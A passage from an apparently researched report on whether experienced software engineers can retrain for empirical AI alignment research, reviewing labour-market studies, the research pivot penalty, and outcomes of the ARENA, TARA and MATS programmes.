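| Working years after training | 35 | 15 |
| Pay given up | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Present value of the gain | $125,000 | $64,000 |
| Net benefit | $75,000 | $14,000 |
| Permanent rise needed to break even | 4.0% | 7.8% |

Both come out ahead, but the 50-year-old only slightly. The gain for older men in Washington was 7 or 8%, so a man of 50 who lost a full year's pay would roughly break even before paying any tuition. He would probably lose less than that. Full-time study reduced older students' earnings by about 75% and younger students' by 60%, and these figures may be too high because some people enrolled after failing to find work.

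Whether the gain lasts matters more than age. If it starts at $5,000 a year and shrinks by $500 each year until it disappears, much as the gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance did, it adds up to only $27,500 over ten years. Neither person then recovers the $50,000.

Some older workers who don't retrain seem to be making a mistake. Humlum and colleagues estimate that public support for retraining would pay for itself for about a third of injured workers in their 40s, several times the share who now retrain. The next person in that age group to enrol would gain about $75,000. But they also found that the people who benefit most tend to enrol first, so an expanded programme reaches people who gain less. The same might happen if an alignment programme doubled its intake, and its early results would then overstate the average gain in the larger programme.

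### Retraining people whose work AI can do

As AI agents take over more coding, some engineers may have to change jobs. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied people from occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks. The US government had paid for their training under its main programme for job seekers. The data cover 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024.

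The study compared each trainee with a similar person who used the same public employment system but received only job-search help. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training was worth about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. Most of the increase came from moves into occupations where AI could do less of the work, and a smaller part came from courses that taught skills useful alongside AI.

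The first version of the paper, from August 2025, had different figures. In it, Hyman and colleagues used 1.6 million training periods up to 2023 and reported an average gain of $1,470 a quarter for exposed workers. Those who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained 29% less than that average.

According to that version, the researchers paired people who came from the same broad occupation, left the programme in the same year and had similar exposure to AI. They then matched them as closely as they could on age, sex, education, location and several other characteristics. Trainees and their matches had earned similar amounts beforehand, even though earnings weren't one of the matching criteria. This is reassuring, but a trainee could still have been more ambitious than a match with the same record. The researchers could follow people for only three quarters after training. The final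 sample also shrank to 108,215 pairs, mainly because most records lacked an occupation.

In this research, "exposure" means that AI could do many of an occupation's tasks, not that the occupation involves working on AI. The lower gain for people who aimed at exposed jobs is therefore not a finding about alignment research, although a research engineer's coding is probably exposed too.

The gains were largest when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a course certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally overlook. But Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber's review of more than 200 evaluations suggests that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce. It is unclear which pattern would hold in a small field like alignment.

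Other data from the same government programme are less encouraging. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined about 23 million periods of participation. Among participants with sufficiently complete records, 45% returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. Success was less common among older participants. Apprenticeships had the best results, but people chose whether to take them, which may partly explain the difference.

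The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5% of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any retraining, and the rest mostly got lighter services such as help finding a job. Their study has no control group, so those figures don't measure the programme's effect. It shows that a large public employment system can serve millions of people while moving few of them into new kinds of work.

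### Do the results carry over to well-paid engineers?

The size of the gains in these studies, and in the randomised trials, is probably a poor guide to what engineers would gain by moving into alignment. The participants were mostly unemployed or badly paid, in several studies by design. Hyman's sample, for instance, excluded anyone who earned more than $50,000 a year. Engineers differ from these participants in some ways that would make the gains larger and in others that would make them smaller.

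Engineers moving into empirical alignment work already have most of the programming skill they need, so their training should be shorter and more likely to succeed. The Danish carpenters succeeded in a similar move, which built on what they knew. But because engineers start with this advantage, their success is less likely to be due to the course, as the Polish mentoring trial suggested for its strongest candidates.

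Engineers also have better alternatives, so they personally gain less from retraining. A software engineer with a secure job is more like the uninjured Danes than the injured ones, and the uninjured workers would have gained almost nothing in lifetime income. Only 1.5% of them enrolled in higher education over ten years, even though it was almost free. Most engineers with good jobs will probably not apply to retrain either.

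For a funder, though, a programme can be more valuable when its participants have good alternatives. Someone who has just lost a job must find another, and may end up in the target industry without help, as about a fifth of the Per Scholas control group did. A settled engineer who doesn't get a fellowship may stay in their current job, in which case the programme would deserve more of the credit for those who do move. But an engineer who applies has already half decided to leave, and might apply directly to a safety organisation if rejected. We can't tell from the labour-market studies which is more common.

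If AI took over enough software work, more engineers might apply because their alternatives would be worse. Even then, many could probably find other good jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI and rates 23.9 million of them as better equipped than the typical worker to manage a job change.

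Many engineers have a financial reason not to retrain. In the payback example, a higher salary eventually makes up for the year without one. But an engineer who leaves a $200,000 job, trains for a year without pay and then takes a research job at $150,000 would be $450,000 behind after five years in the new job, and would fall another $50,000 behind each year after that. Someone who makes this move must want the work for its own sake, and such people may well have found a way into the field without a course. The best-paid jobs at AI companies and at METR are exceptions, since an engineer might earn more there.

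A stipend can cover much of the income lost during training, but it can't remove a permanent pay cut. Money also doesn't remove every obstacle. Denmark offered injured workers free tuition and income support, but only about 13% had enrolled in a degree after ten years.

For the alignment field, the return on retraining would be the research people go on to do, so the importance of age depends on how far ahead a funder looks. After a year of training, a 30-year-old could do research for another 35 years and a 50-year-old for another 15. But a funder who cares mainly about the next ten years, because AI is advancing so quickly, would get nine years of work from either of them. The length of training would then matter much more than age, because a three-year degree like the Danish ones would take up almost a third of those ten years.

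Research output is also harder to infer from these studies than employment is. A worker can get a job in a new occupation, keep it and earn more without ever having to choose a good research question. The Danish workers' low starting position suggests that even senior engineers may begin as juniors who need close supervision. That lowers the likely research gain, at least in the first few years. It doesn't show how good these engineers would eventually become, and the record of scientists who change topic is a better guide to that than any study of earnings.

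## Do scientists and engineers stay productive when they change field?

Papers and patents measure research output more directly than earnings do. Most of the evidence is about established researchers who took up a new topic. On average, the further they moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. There is less evidence on people who change field under supervision, but it is somewhat more encouraging.

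### The pivot penalty

The largest study, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), measured how far each of millions of papers and patents departed from its authors' earlier work.

They did this with reference lists. A researcher's earlier papers cite some journals often and others never, which gives a rough profile of the knowledge that the researcher draws on. A new paper has a profile too. If *a* lists how often the earlier papers cited each journal, and *b* does the same for the new paper, then:

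pivot = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the scientist's earlier papers, and 1 if it cites none of those journals. A biologist who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has made a pivot of 0.5. For patents, the measure uses technology classes instead of journals.

Papers that stayed closest to a researcher's earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for papers that moved furthest away. Patents also had less impact the further inventors moved from their earlier work. This drop in impact appeared at every career stage and had grown over five decades.

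Researchers usually choose when to pivot, and those whose work has stalled may be more eager to do so, which makes the effect of the pivot itself hard to isolate. The COVID-19 pandemic partly avoids this problem because it drew scientists from many fields into one new topic at the same time. COVID papers received unusually many citations overall, but those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work had less impact than those by scientists from nearby fields. Like alignment, COVID research was young and urgent, and people with closely related experience kept an advantage even though nobody had studied the new virus for long.

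Citations reflect how other researchers receive a paper as well as how good it is. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hill's team found support for the idea that researchers' expertise, reputation and professional networks don't carry over to a new field. An unknown newcomer could therefore do good work that few people notice. Prejudice against work that crosses fields is probably not the whole explanation. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, a study of journals and their reviewers, found only modest differences in how they rated such work, some of which favoured it.

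In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, Evaluator 1 (2025) praised the working paper's data but thought it didn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The referee also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the result, and questioned the use of journals to represent fields.

The measure's larger gaps for retraining are that it requires earlier publications, which many software engineers don't have, and that it compares each paper with the author's previous ones. Someone who stays in a new field therefore gradually stops counting as a pivoter, so the penalty describes the first work after a move. It can't show how good the same person becomes after several years, or whether a mentor would have helped.

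### Changing field as a doctoral student

Doctoral students who change subject have supervisors. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 applications made between 2013 and 2023 to PhD programmes at one large American university. In 38.5% of the applications, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme.

The researchers scored the distance between subjects by comparing the words in published abstracts. On this scale, a move from computer hardware to computer science theory scores 0.07, physics to astronomy 0.32, and psychology to neuroscience 0.64. The average change of subject scored 0.305, about the distance from physics to astronomy.

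Students who had changed subject took longer to graduate. At any given point, those who had made an average-sized change of subject were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than similar students who hadn't changed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, so the true difference could be very small. The comparison adjusted for grades, test scores, the rank of the student's previous university and several other characteristics.

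Once enrolled, however, they published about as much as other students, and their papers received about as many citations. This is the most encouraging result for retraining, but admissions committees were less likely to accept applicants from other subjects, so those who got in may have been stronger in ways that grades don't show. The publication data are also rough, because the researchers matched students to papers by name and counted the 28.4% of students they couldn't find as having published nothing.

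Even if supervision does remove the penalty for changing field, an alignment fellowship typically provides only a few months of supervision, compared with years in a doctorate. Doctoral students are also mostly at the start of their careers, so they have less expertise to leave behind than a 40-year-old engineer.

### What it takes to make a scientist move

Established scientists seem to know that changing field would set them back, because they ask for a lot of money to do it. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes a study of grant competitions at the US National Institutes of Health. Each competition set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

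Myers knew how much money each competition offered, how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched its topic, and which scientists applied. If scientists pass up a large grant on an unfamiliar topic but apply for a smaller one close to their own work, their choices show how much money it would take to change their direction. Myers estimated that scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%. In an earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that it took an extra $1 million a year to get a scientist to move one standard deviation, a difference Myers described as qualitatively small.

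Familiarity affected the decision to apply much more than money did. Being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Myers also tested whether the grants changed the winners' research. Some scientists had better odds than others with equally good proposals because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Comparing these groups showed that winning a grant led scientists to publish more, and to publish work closer to the agency's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

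The $4 million was for research projects, not for a scientist's salary, so it does not measure the cost of recruiting one alignment researcher. The scientists could also keep applying for grants in their own areas, whereas people who apply for an alignment fellowship have already decided that they would like to move. The estimate is more relevant to a funder who hopes to use grants to turn established laboratories towards alignment. Interest would probably come mainly from laboratories that already do similar work, and some of them may return to their previous topics when the money ends.

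However, Myers (2020) found in the published article, *The Elasticity of Science*, that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Physicists also tend to move to areas where they can use what they already know. Gautheron (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that the effort needed to learn a new area affected how they shifted their research as the field changed.

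### The mathematicians who moved

The collapse of the Soviet Union pushed some American mathematicians out of their usual topics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, and about a third of them settled in the United States. They were concentrated in areas such as differential equations, which accounted for almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s and about 5% of American ones.

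Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used this as a natural experiment. They labelled the ten most popular Soviet fields "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style", then studied Americans who had started publishing before 1992. Those whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field suddenly had many new competitors, while the rest had few. None of them could have foreseen the new competition when they chose their first topic.

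Before the influx, mathematicians who had started in Soviet-style fields wrote 30 to 35% of their later papers in American-style fields. By 2005 that share reached about 50%. Mathematicians who had started in American-style fields changed little. The influx raised the probability of moving by about 12 percentage points, after allowing for individual differences and general trends.

Mathematicians who changed field took longer than usual to publish their first paper in the new one. American mathematicians normally published about once a year. Before 1992, those from Soviet-style fields published their first American-style paper an average of 2.3 years after their previous paper. After 1992, the average was 5.1 years. Part of that increase came from differences in who moved and when. Compared with the same people's usual gaps between papers, the first paper in a new field took about 0.8 years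 longer before 1992 and 2.1 years longer afterward.

Learning a new area would explain the delay, but a mathematician may also change topic because they haven't managed to publish for three years. Borjas and Doran say that their experiment can't separate these two explanations. Competition among the movers may also have added to the delay, since many people were leaving the same few fields at once.

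The most productive mathematicians were the least likely to change field. The influx of Soviet mathematicians had almost no effect on whether those in roughly the top 1% moved. When productive mathematicians did change field, the move delayed them less than it delayed others. Borjas and Doran conclude that the most productive stayed because they gained from skilled Soviet colleagues, not because moving would have been harder for them.

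Myers's grants attracted productive scientists, whereas competition mostly drove out less productive ones. This suggests that the reason for a move affects who makes it. If so, engineers who leave good jobs because alignment interests them could be stronger, as a group, than those who apply after AI has taken over their old work. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

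### Which skills carry over

How much of a person's experience remains useful after a career change depends partly on how similar the two jobs are. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, call the part that carries over "task-specific human capital", meaning skill at a task, which is valuable in any job that uses that task. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps most of it, but would keep much less as a baker.

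They measured the distance between occupations with the formula Hill's team used for papers, but with tasks instead of journals. A German survey had asked about 30,000 employees, on four occasions, which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, teaching, planning and selling. Paper making and printing were the closest pair of occupations, at 0.002. The most distant move was between banking and unskilled construction work.

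Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 West German men. They estimated that a university graduate who lost his job after ten years in the same occupation would earn 12.3% less if he moved to an occupation with similar tasks and 30.1% less if he moved to a distant one. The estimates come from men whose workplaces closed, so few of them had chosen to leave. However, they did choose their next occupation, which could bias the results. Gathmann and Schönberg's 2010 article reaches the same general conclusion, that skills are more portable than economists had thought.

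Experience also led people to move to occupations closer to their old ones. Among graduates, ten years of work shortened the average move by 0.16, which is large given that the average distance between occupations was 0.24. Experienced people have more to lose from a distant move, and they have had more time to find work that suits them.

The formula gives the same distance in both directions, a weakness that matters for engineers. Suppose software engineers write code, debug it and maintain the systems that run it. Research engineers do these three tasks and also design experiments and interpret the results. The formula gives a distance of about 0.23 whichever way someone moves, but a software engineer who goes into research has two new tasks to learn, while a research engineer who goes into software has none. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) criticise earlier measures for this symmetry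 and find that the direction of a move helps explain how workers fare after losing a job.

The table below applies the idea to a software engineer who moves into empirical alignment research. It is an inference from what the two jobs involve, not a result from any of these studies.

| Task | In software engineering | In alignment research | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Find out why a service fails | Find out why an experiment gives strange numbers | Mostly |
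| Building infrastructure | Keep a system running for many users | Run thousands of test conversations reliably | Yes |
| Reading large codebases | Change a product that others wrote | Change another team's training or evaluation code | Yes |
| Choosing questions | Work towards a goal that customers or managers set | Decide which experiment is worth running | Little |
| Designing controls | Check output against a known right answer | Find a comparison that rules out other explanations | Partly |
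| Judging weak evidence | See whether a test passes | Decide whether a small difference is real | Little |

Engineers vary in what they already know. Someone who has spent years running online experiments for a large website already knows about control groups and noisy data. A physicist or statistician may have the last two skills in the table but lack the second and third. Debugging skills carry over imperfectly because broken research code often produces a plausible but wrong number instead of crashing, so the researcher has to be suspicious enough to check.

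Coding can fill most of a research day, so research overlaps heavily with software engineering in hours spent. But hours are a poor guide to what makes a project succeed. A badly chosen question can waste all of them, which is why employers value research taste so highly.

### The case for outsiders

Alignment might still benefit from people who change field, even if most are less productive at first, because a few could bring methods that the field lacks. Xiang and colleagues give several precedents: physicists helped launch molecular biology, psychologists changed how economists understand decisions, and computer scientists brought new computational methods to the social sciences.

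A young field can make good use of skills from other fields. For example, if one model misbehaves in 20 of 100 conversations and another in 28 of 100, an experienced statistician would see at once that the difference could easily be due to chance. An engineer who has run large systems could make it easy to collect 1,000 conversations from each model, which would usually be enough to tell whether the difference is real. Neither person would need to have chosen the research question. The 2024 MATS interviews also fit this view, since almost all the strong experimenters the interviewers knew of had first proved themselves elsewhere.

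These examples leave out the failures. Histories of molecular biology describe the physicists who succeeded, and few people keep track of those who gave up. The MATS interviewers likewise knew about the people who had made it into the field. Xiang and colleagues looked for exceptional successes among all the students who enrolled. On the study's main measure, students who changed subject were no more likely than others to be in the top 20% of their year for publications or citations, so changing subject didn't appear to be a gamble with a small chance of a large reward.

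That result makes it less likely that outsiders are often exceptional, but it doesn't rule out a rare and very valuable contribution. Reaching the top 20% of a PhD cohort is much easier than founding a discipline, and something that happens once in several thousand careers probably wouldn't show up in a study of one university. Counting citations to a newcomer's own papers also leaves out some of the benefit. If a former engineer builds a tool that lets fifty colleagues work faster, most of the gain appears in the colleagues' papers.

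Both sides could therefore be right. Changing field could make most of the people who do it less productive and still benefit the field they join. A funder would need to know which effect is larger, and how long the drop in productivity lasts.

### What would decide between them

A useful study would follow experienced newcomers through several alignment projects and compare them with people who entered by the usual academic route and had similar mentoring. Researchers who didn't know the participants' backgrounds would grade the work, so that reputation couldn't affect the scores. The study would also have to count people who left.

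If the newcomers did worse on their first project but had caught up by their third, the penalty would be a temporary effect of retraining. If they were still behind by then, and the gap was wider for people from more distant occupations, retraining would look much less promising as a source of independent researchers. To test the case for outsiders, the study would also need to record how often other teams adopted the newcomers' tools and methods.

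A programme could learn more by randomly assigning some newcomers a well-defined project and letting the others design their own. If experienced engineers matched the comparison group on assigned projects but fell behind on projects they designed themselves, their engineering skills would have carried over, but they would lack the judgement to choose a project. The field could employ them productively as research engineers straight away, but only while it had enough researchers to give them good questions.

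## How long does an experienced engineer need to learn the work?

A good engineer can learn the standard tools of empirical alignment research in about five weeks of full-time study. Learning to choose and judge experiments takes much longer, and the evidence on it is mostly advice from practitioners. The best records of how engineers learn the tools come from ARENA, a London bootcamp that surveys participants when they arrive and on the last day.

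ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It selected 35 people, eight of whom couldn't attend. Of the 27 who started, 26 finished. In the call for its ninth course, ARENA asks participants to do about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises. It covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend.

### Five weeks in London

On most days, participants hear a lecture and then work through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call.

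The first week is optional, though almost everyone took it in 2026. It covers neural networks, which contain huge sets of numbers that training adjusts little by little to reduce the network's errors. Participants practise this in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

In the second week they build a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and then study interpretability. One method they learn is the linear probe, a simple test of whether a model's internal activity reveals information such as whether a statement is true. Several participants found the pace too fast, and some got through only about half the material.

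The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Participants program two standard algorithms, then study how AI companies use rewards based on human preferences to shape a language model's behaviour. In the fourth week they build evaluations. They choose a danger to test for, generate questions with a language model, run the tests with software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and build an AI agent.

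Participants spend the last week on a project, typically trying to reproduce the results of a published paper. The project resembles the test that Google DeepMind's safety team once suggested for research engineers, but participants have days instead of a few hundred hours.

| Week | Topic | Average self-rating out of 10, before and after | Estimated time to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks | 5.7 → 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
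| 2 | Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 → 6.4 | 2.4 weeks |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| 4 | Evaluations | 3.7 → 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |
| 5 | Final project | – | – |

Participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material from the four taught weeks on their own. By that estimate, the course saved them 5.6 weeks, mostly on reinforcement learning and neural networks. It saved them almost no time on evaluations, even though evaluations are typical projects for newcomers.

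Their comments help explain why. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to choose a baseline and tell whether a difference is statistically significant. A competent programmer can quickly learn to send questions to a model and score the answers. But Bloom's developers spent much of their effort checking whether its scores were meaningful, and a week of exercises leaves little time to practise that.

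### How far to trust the ratings

The gains in the table are changes in confidence. ARENA gives applicants a coding test before it admits them, but it relies on surveys to judge what they learn. Participants were more confident about specific tasks than about whole subjects. Their average confidence in building one kind of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. Asking about a specific task is more meaningful than asking how good someone is at reinforcement learning in general, but participants can still misjudge their ability.

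People's standards also change as they learn. Suppose an engineer who has read a few articles on interpretability rates her knowledge 5 out of 10, then realises during the course that she should have said 2. If she now gives herself 6, the survey records a gain of one point when the real gain was four. ARENA acknowledged this problem after its sixth course and has since asked participants how accurate their first ratings were. After the seventh course, roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. After the eighth, most said about right and two said too high. A sizeable minority said too low, which means that their recorded gains are too large.

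The bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The participants were motivated, and eight had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so they would have learned something in those weeks anyway. They estimated that the material would take 9.6 weeks to learn alone. At that rate, four weeks of studying alone would cover roughly two-fifths of it (4 ÷ 9.6 ≈ 0.42), and the course would account for only the other three-fifths.

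That calculation assumes that participants would otherwise have studied full-time on their own, and many wouldn't have. One participant said that ARENA hadn't taught the material much faster than self-study, but had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". For someone like that, the course may have caused nearly all of the learning.

A trial could settle the question fairly cheaply. ARENA's exercises are free online, and far more people apply than it can take. ARENA could hold a lottery among applicants who only just qualify, wait three months, and give winners and losers the same practical test, such as finding a flaw planted in an evaluation. Researchers have already measured skills against a control group in the trial of coding courses in Buenos Aires and Bogotá.

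### Jobs, and who the participants were

On the last day of ARENA's eighth course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. All six had secured them before the course began, so the course can't have led to them. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which began because the participants were in the building. ARENA describes these two as placements that would not have happened otherwise, but neither had yet led to a job. Most of the other participants were applying or planned to.

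A survey on the last day of a course is too early to judge the course by the jobs participants get. It does show that some people use ARENA to prepare for a job they already have. ARENA said the same of its fifth course, where eight people had job offers and most already had them when the course began.

The eighth course also provides little evidence about experienced engineers, because it had so few. Only four participants had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers, and only one was working as a software engineer when the course began. Twelve held or were studying for doctorates, in subjects including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

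| Course | Participants | Experienced software engineers | Estimated weeks to learn alone | Jobs confirmed by the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | 10 (over four years) | 10.2 | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 5 (over one year) | 9.3 | 8, mostly held before |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 6 (over one year) | 10.8 | 4 |
| ARENA 7.0, winter 2026 | 29 | 7 (at least one year) | 9.4 | None reported |
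| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 4 (over one year) | 9.6 | 6, all held before |

The counts only loosely support ARENA's description of its earlier courses as weighted towards mid-career software engineers. Engineers with more than four years' experience made up almost a third of the 2024 course. In the next three courses, the share was between 18 and 24%, even with the threshold lowered to one year. ARENA also uses "mid-career" broadly. It applied the term to many participants in the seventh course, the vast majority of whom were in their mid-twenties to early thirties, so some of them probably had well under eight years of work experience.

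ARENA's sixth course included a 53-year-old who had worked in software, management consulting and academia. This participant and the youngest, an 18-year-old student, were similarly satisfied that they had met their goals. But this is only one experienced participant, and ARENA doesn't publish its ratings or time estimates by age or profession. Experienced engineers may need less time than average for the programming and more for mathematics they haven't used in years.

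All five reports cover participants only up to the last day of the course. In its call for applicants to the ninth course, ARENA says that former participants work as engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but doesn't give numbers. Someone could look up all 143 people from these five courses on LinkedIn, as research assistants did for the Polish trials. This would show how many of the 2024 engineers now do alignment work, though not whether the course was the reason.

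### Keeping the job and studying on Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches ARENA's material to people who can't take five weeks away from work and family to study in London. Its first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in person on 14 Saturdays, from 9:30 to 5:00, with a teaching assistant online. They worked in pairs and covered roughly one ARENA day each week. They also studied outside the sessions for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week, for a weekly total of about 11 hours.

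At that pace the whole ARENA course would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers left out reinforcement learning, which ARENA's participants thought would take longest to learn alone. Several people asked for it afterwards.

TARA admitted 21 of its 46 applicants, without interviews or a coding test, and 19 finished. To finish, they had to attend at least ten sessions and complete a project. Each participant paid a deposit of A$150, and those who finished got it back with an extra A$15.

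The finishers estimated their chances of completing the ARENA curriculum on their own at 42% on average, and nine of the 19 estimated 30% or lower. TARA's completion rate was 90%, which suggests that regular sessions make a large difference, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the 42% refers to the full curriculum and TARA taught only part of it. The 42% is also a guess by people who had just finished a course they liked, and it excludes the two who dropped out.

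The course cost A$899 per participant, and an additional student would have cost only A$382. However, TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* notes that the organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and that the cost would otherwise have been much higher. The venues were also free.

By the time of the first report, one TARA participant had accepted a place on a research programme, and three had found part-time AI safety work because of their projects. In a six-month follow-up, TARA found that 29% had won further fellowships and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes* (2026) reports that after a year, 9 of the 15 graduates TARA had tracked (60%) had obtained a fellowship or a role. If none of the four untracked graduates had obtained either, the share would be 47%.

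TARA has published more about its graduates' later careers than ARENA has, but it had no control group either. Its applicants already wanted to enter the field, so some would probably have done so without the course. Only 45% of TARA's participants were full-time professionals, and TARA doesn't report their results separately from the students'.

The format seems easy to copy. Kyriacos (2026) reported in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick Takes* that TARA had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026, nearly three times as many as finished ARENA's summer course. Each teaching assistant supports about 26 people in two cities. For its second round, TARA offered teaching assistants A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, which comes to roughly A$560 per participant over 14 weeks.

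### Learning tools and learning research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who mentors MATS fellows, thinks newcomers should spend as little time as possible on courses. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) allows at most a month for the basics. Newcomers then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to sprints of one or two weeks, the best of which grow into full projects. The advice applies to interpretability, which Nanda considers unusually easy to learn alone because the experiments are quick and need little computing power.

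Nanda gives this order because feedback comes sooner for some skills than for others. An engineer who writes a faulty experiment may find out within minutes, and so can learn from dozens of mistakes in a week. Research taste develops slowly, however fast the engineer codes, because it may take months to find out that a question was a poor choice. With ten-week projects, an engineer would get about five such lessons a year.

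A mentor can shorten the learning process by explaining in an afternoon why an idea is unlikely to work. Nanda advises people without much research taste yet to borrow a question from a mentor or extend an existing paper slightly. Novices tend to become confident in their own ideas before they can recognise the bad ones. A senior engineer who is used to being right about software may be especially prone to this.

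TARA's experience suggests the same. Participants had three weeks for a project of their choice, and the organisers concluded that ready-made project proposals might have produced better work. ARENA's participants also regularly ask for more project time.

The tools also go out of date quickly. ARENA warns that methods in the field can become obsolete within months, and it added a chapter on alignment experiments between its seventh and eighth courses. An engineer who took the course in 2024 would need to relearn parts of it.

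### From first course to independent research

The table shows the estimated time an engineer with ten years in web development would need before they could choose and run a worthwhile project without supervision. This engineer knows Python well, has forgotten some mathematics and has never trained a model. The part-time column assumes TARA's 11 hours a week instead of a 40-hour week, so everything after the course takes about 3.6 times as long.

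| Stage | Full-time | Part-time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tools | 5 weeks | 25 weeks | Timetable (ARENA) and organisers' estimate (TARA) |
| Small practice projects | 2–4 weeks | 7–15 weeks | Nanda's advice |
| First mentored project | 10 weeks | 36 weeks | Timetable (MATS); part-time figure calculated |
| More supervised research | 26–52 weeks | 95–189 weeks | Guess, based on the length of MATS extensions |
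| Total | 43–71 weeks | 163–265 weeks | |

Only the lengths of the full-time courses are firmly known, and they don't measure what people can do at the end. The fourth stage is the longest and the least certain. MATS found that 75% of the people in its early-2024 extension had published something, but a publication doesn't show who chose the research question. Even established mathematicians were slow to publish after changing fields, so a year of supervised research could be too little for an engineer who has never done research.

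The full-time total also excludes waiting time. Applications for ARENA's summer course closed on 8 March 2026, eleven weeks before it began. MATS took applications until 7 June for a fellowship that ran from 28 September to 4 December. An engineer on the ARENA course therefore had to apply to MATS by the end of the second week, before reaching reinforcement learning or evaluations. If MATS accepted them, they had three months between the course and the fellowship for practice projects. They would have finished their first mentored project 28 weeks after their first class and nine months after applying to ARENA. Another 26 to 52 weeks of research would bring the total to between 12 and 18 months from the first class.

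An engineer who wants a research engineering job doesn't need to complete every stage, because someone else will usually set the questions. They might be ready to apply after the practice projects, about two months into full-time study. *How to Be an AI Safety Research Engineer*, a practitioner's guide, advises people to allow about a year for learning and job hunting together. If both estimates are right, job hunting takes up most of that year.

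Studying part-time delays the first two stages by about six or seven months, which many people with a salary to protect would accept. But at 11 hours a week, the research stages would take roughly two and a half to four years. Few people would keep that up, and the field's questions would change in the meantime. An engineer who can take only a few months off would therefore do better to learn the tools on Saturdays and save the leave for research with a mentor.

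## What happens to people after AI safety fellowships, and how much did the fellowships cause?

An engineer who wants to do mentored research usually needs a fellowship. Most fellows whose careers anyone has traced went on to work in AI safety, but nobody knows how many would have done so anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) is an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part, although all of them reject most applicants and keep the applicants' scores and contact details. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

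### Where MATS fellows went

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently, which gives MATS's headline figure of 78%. Only one respondent was working on making AI more capable.

Taking a job and doing independent research would be very different for someone who would be giving up a salary. Independent researchers often live on short grants, which one respondent, who had applied for safety jobs for years, had found too stressful.

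The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni (72 ÷ 0.46), so about 85 didn't reply. Roughly 56 of the 72 respondents worked in alignment. The true share was therefore between 36% (56 ÷ 157), if none of the other 85 did, and 90% (141 ÷ 157), if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely. People who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer a survey about it. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work in alignment, the true share was about 57%.

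In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS said about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, but it didn't explain how it traced them. In another announcement, MATS applied the figure only to people who had graduated before 2025. But in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from January 2026, Kidd applied it to all 446 fellows up to then. Kidd first described the 80% as having permanent jobs, then added that some were independent researchers with grants, so the figure, like the 78%, is not an employment rate.

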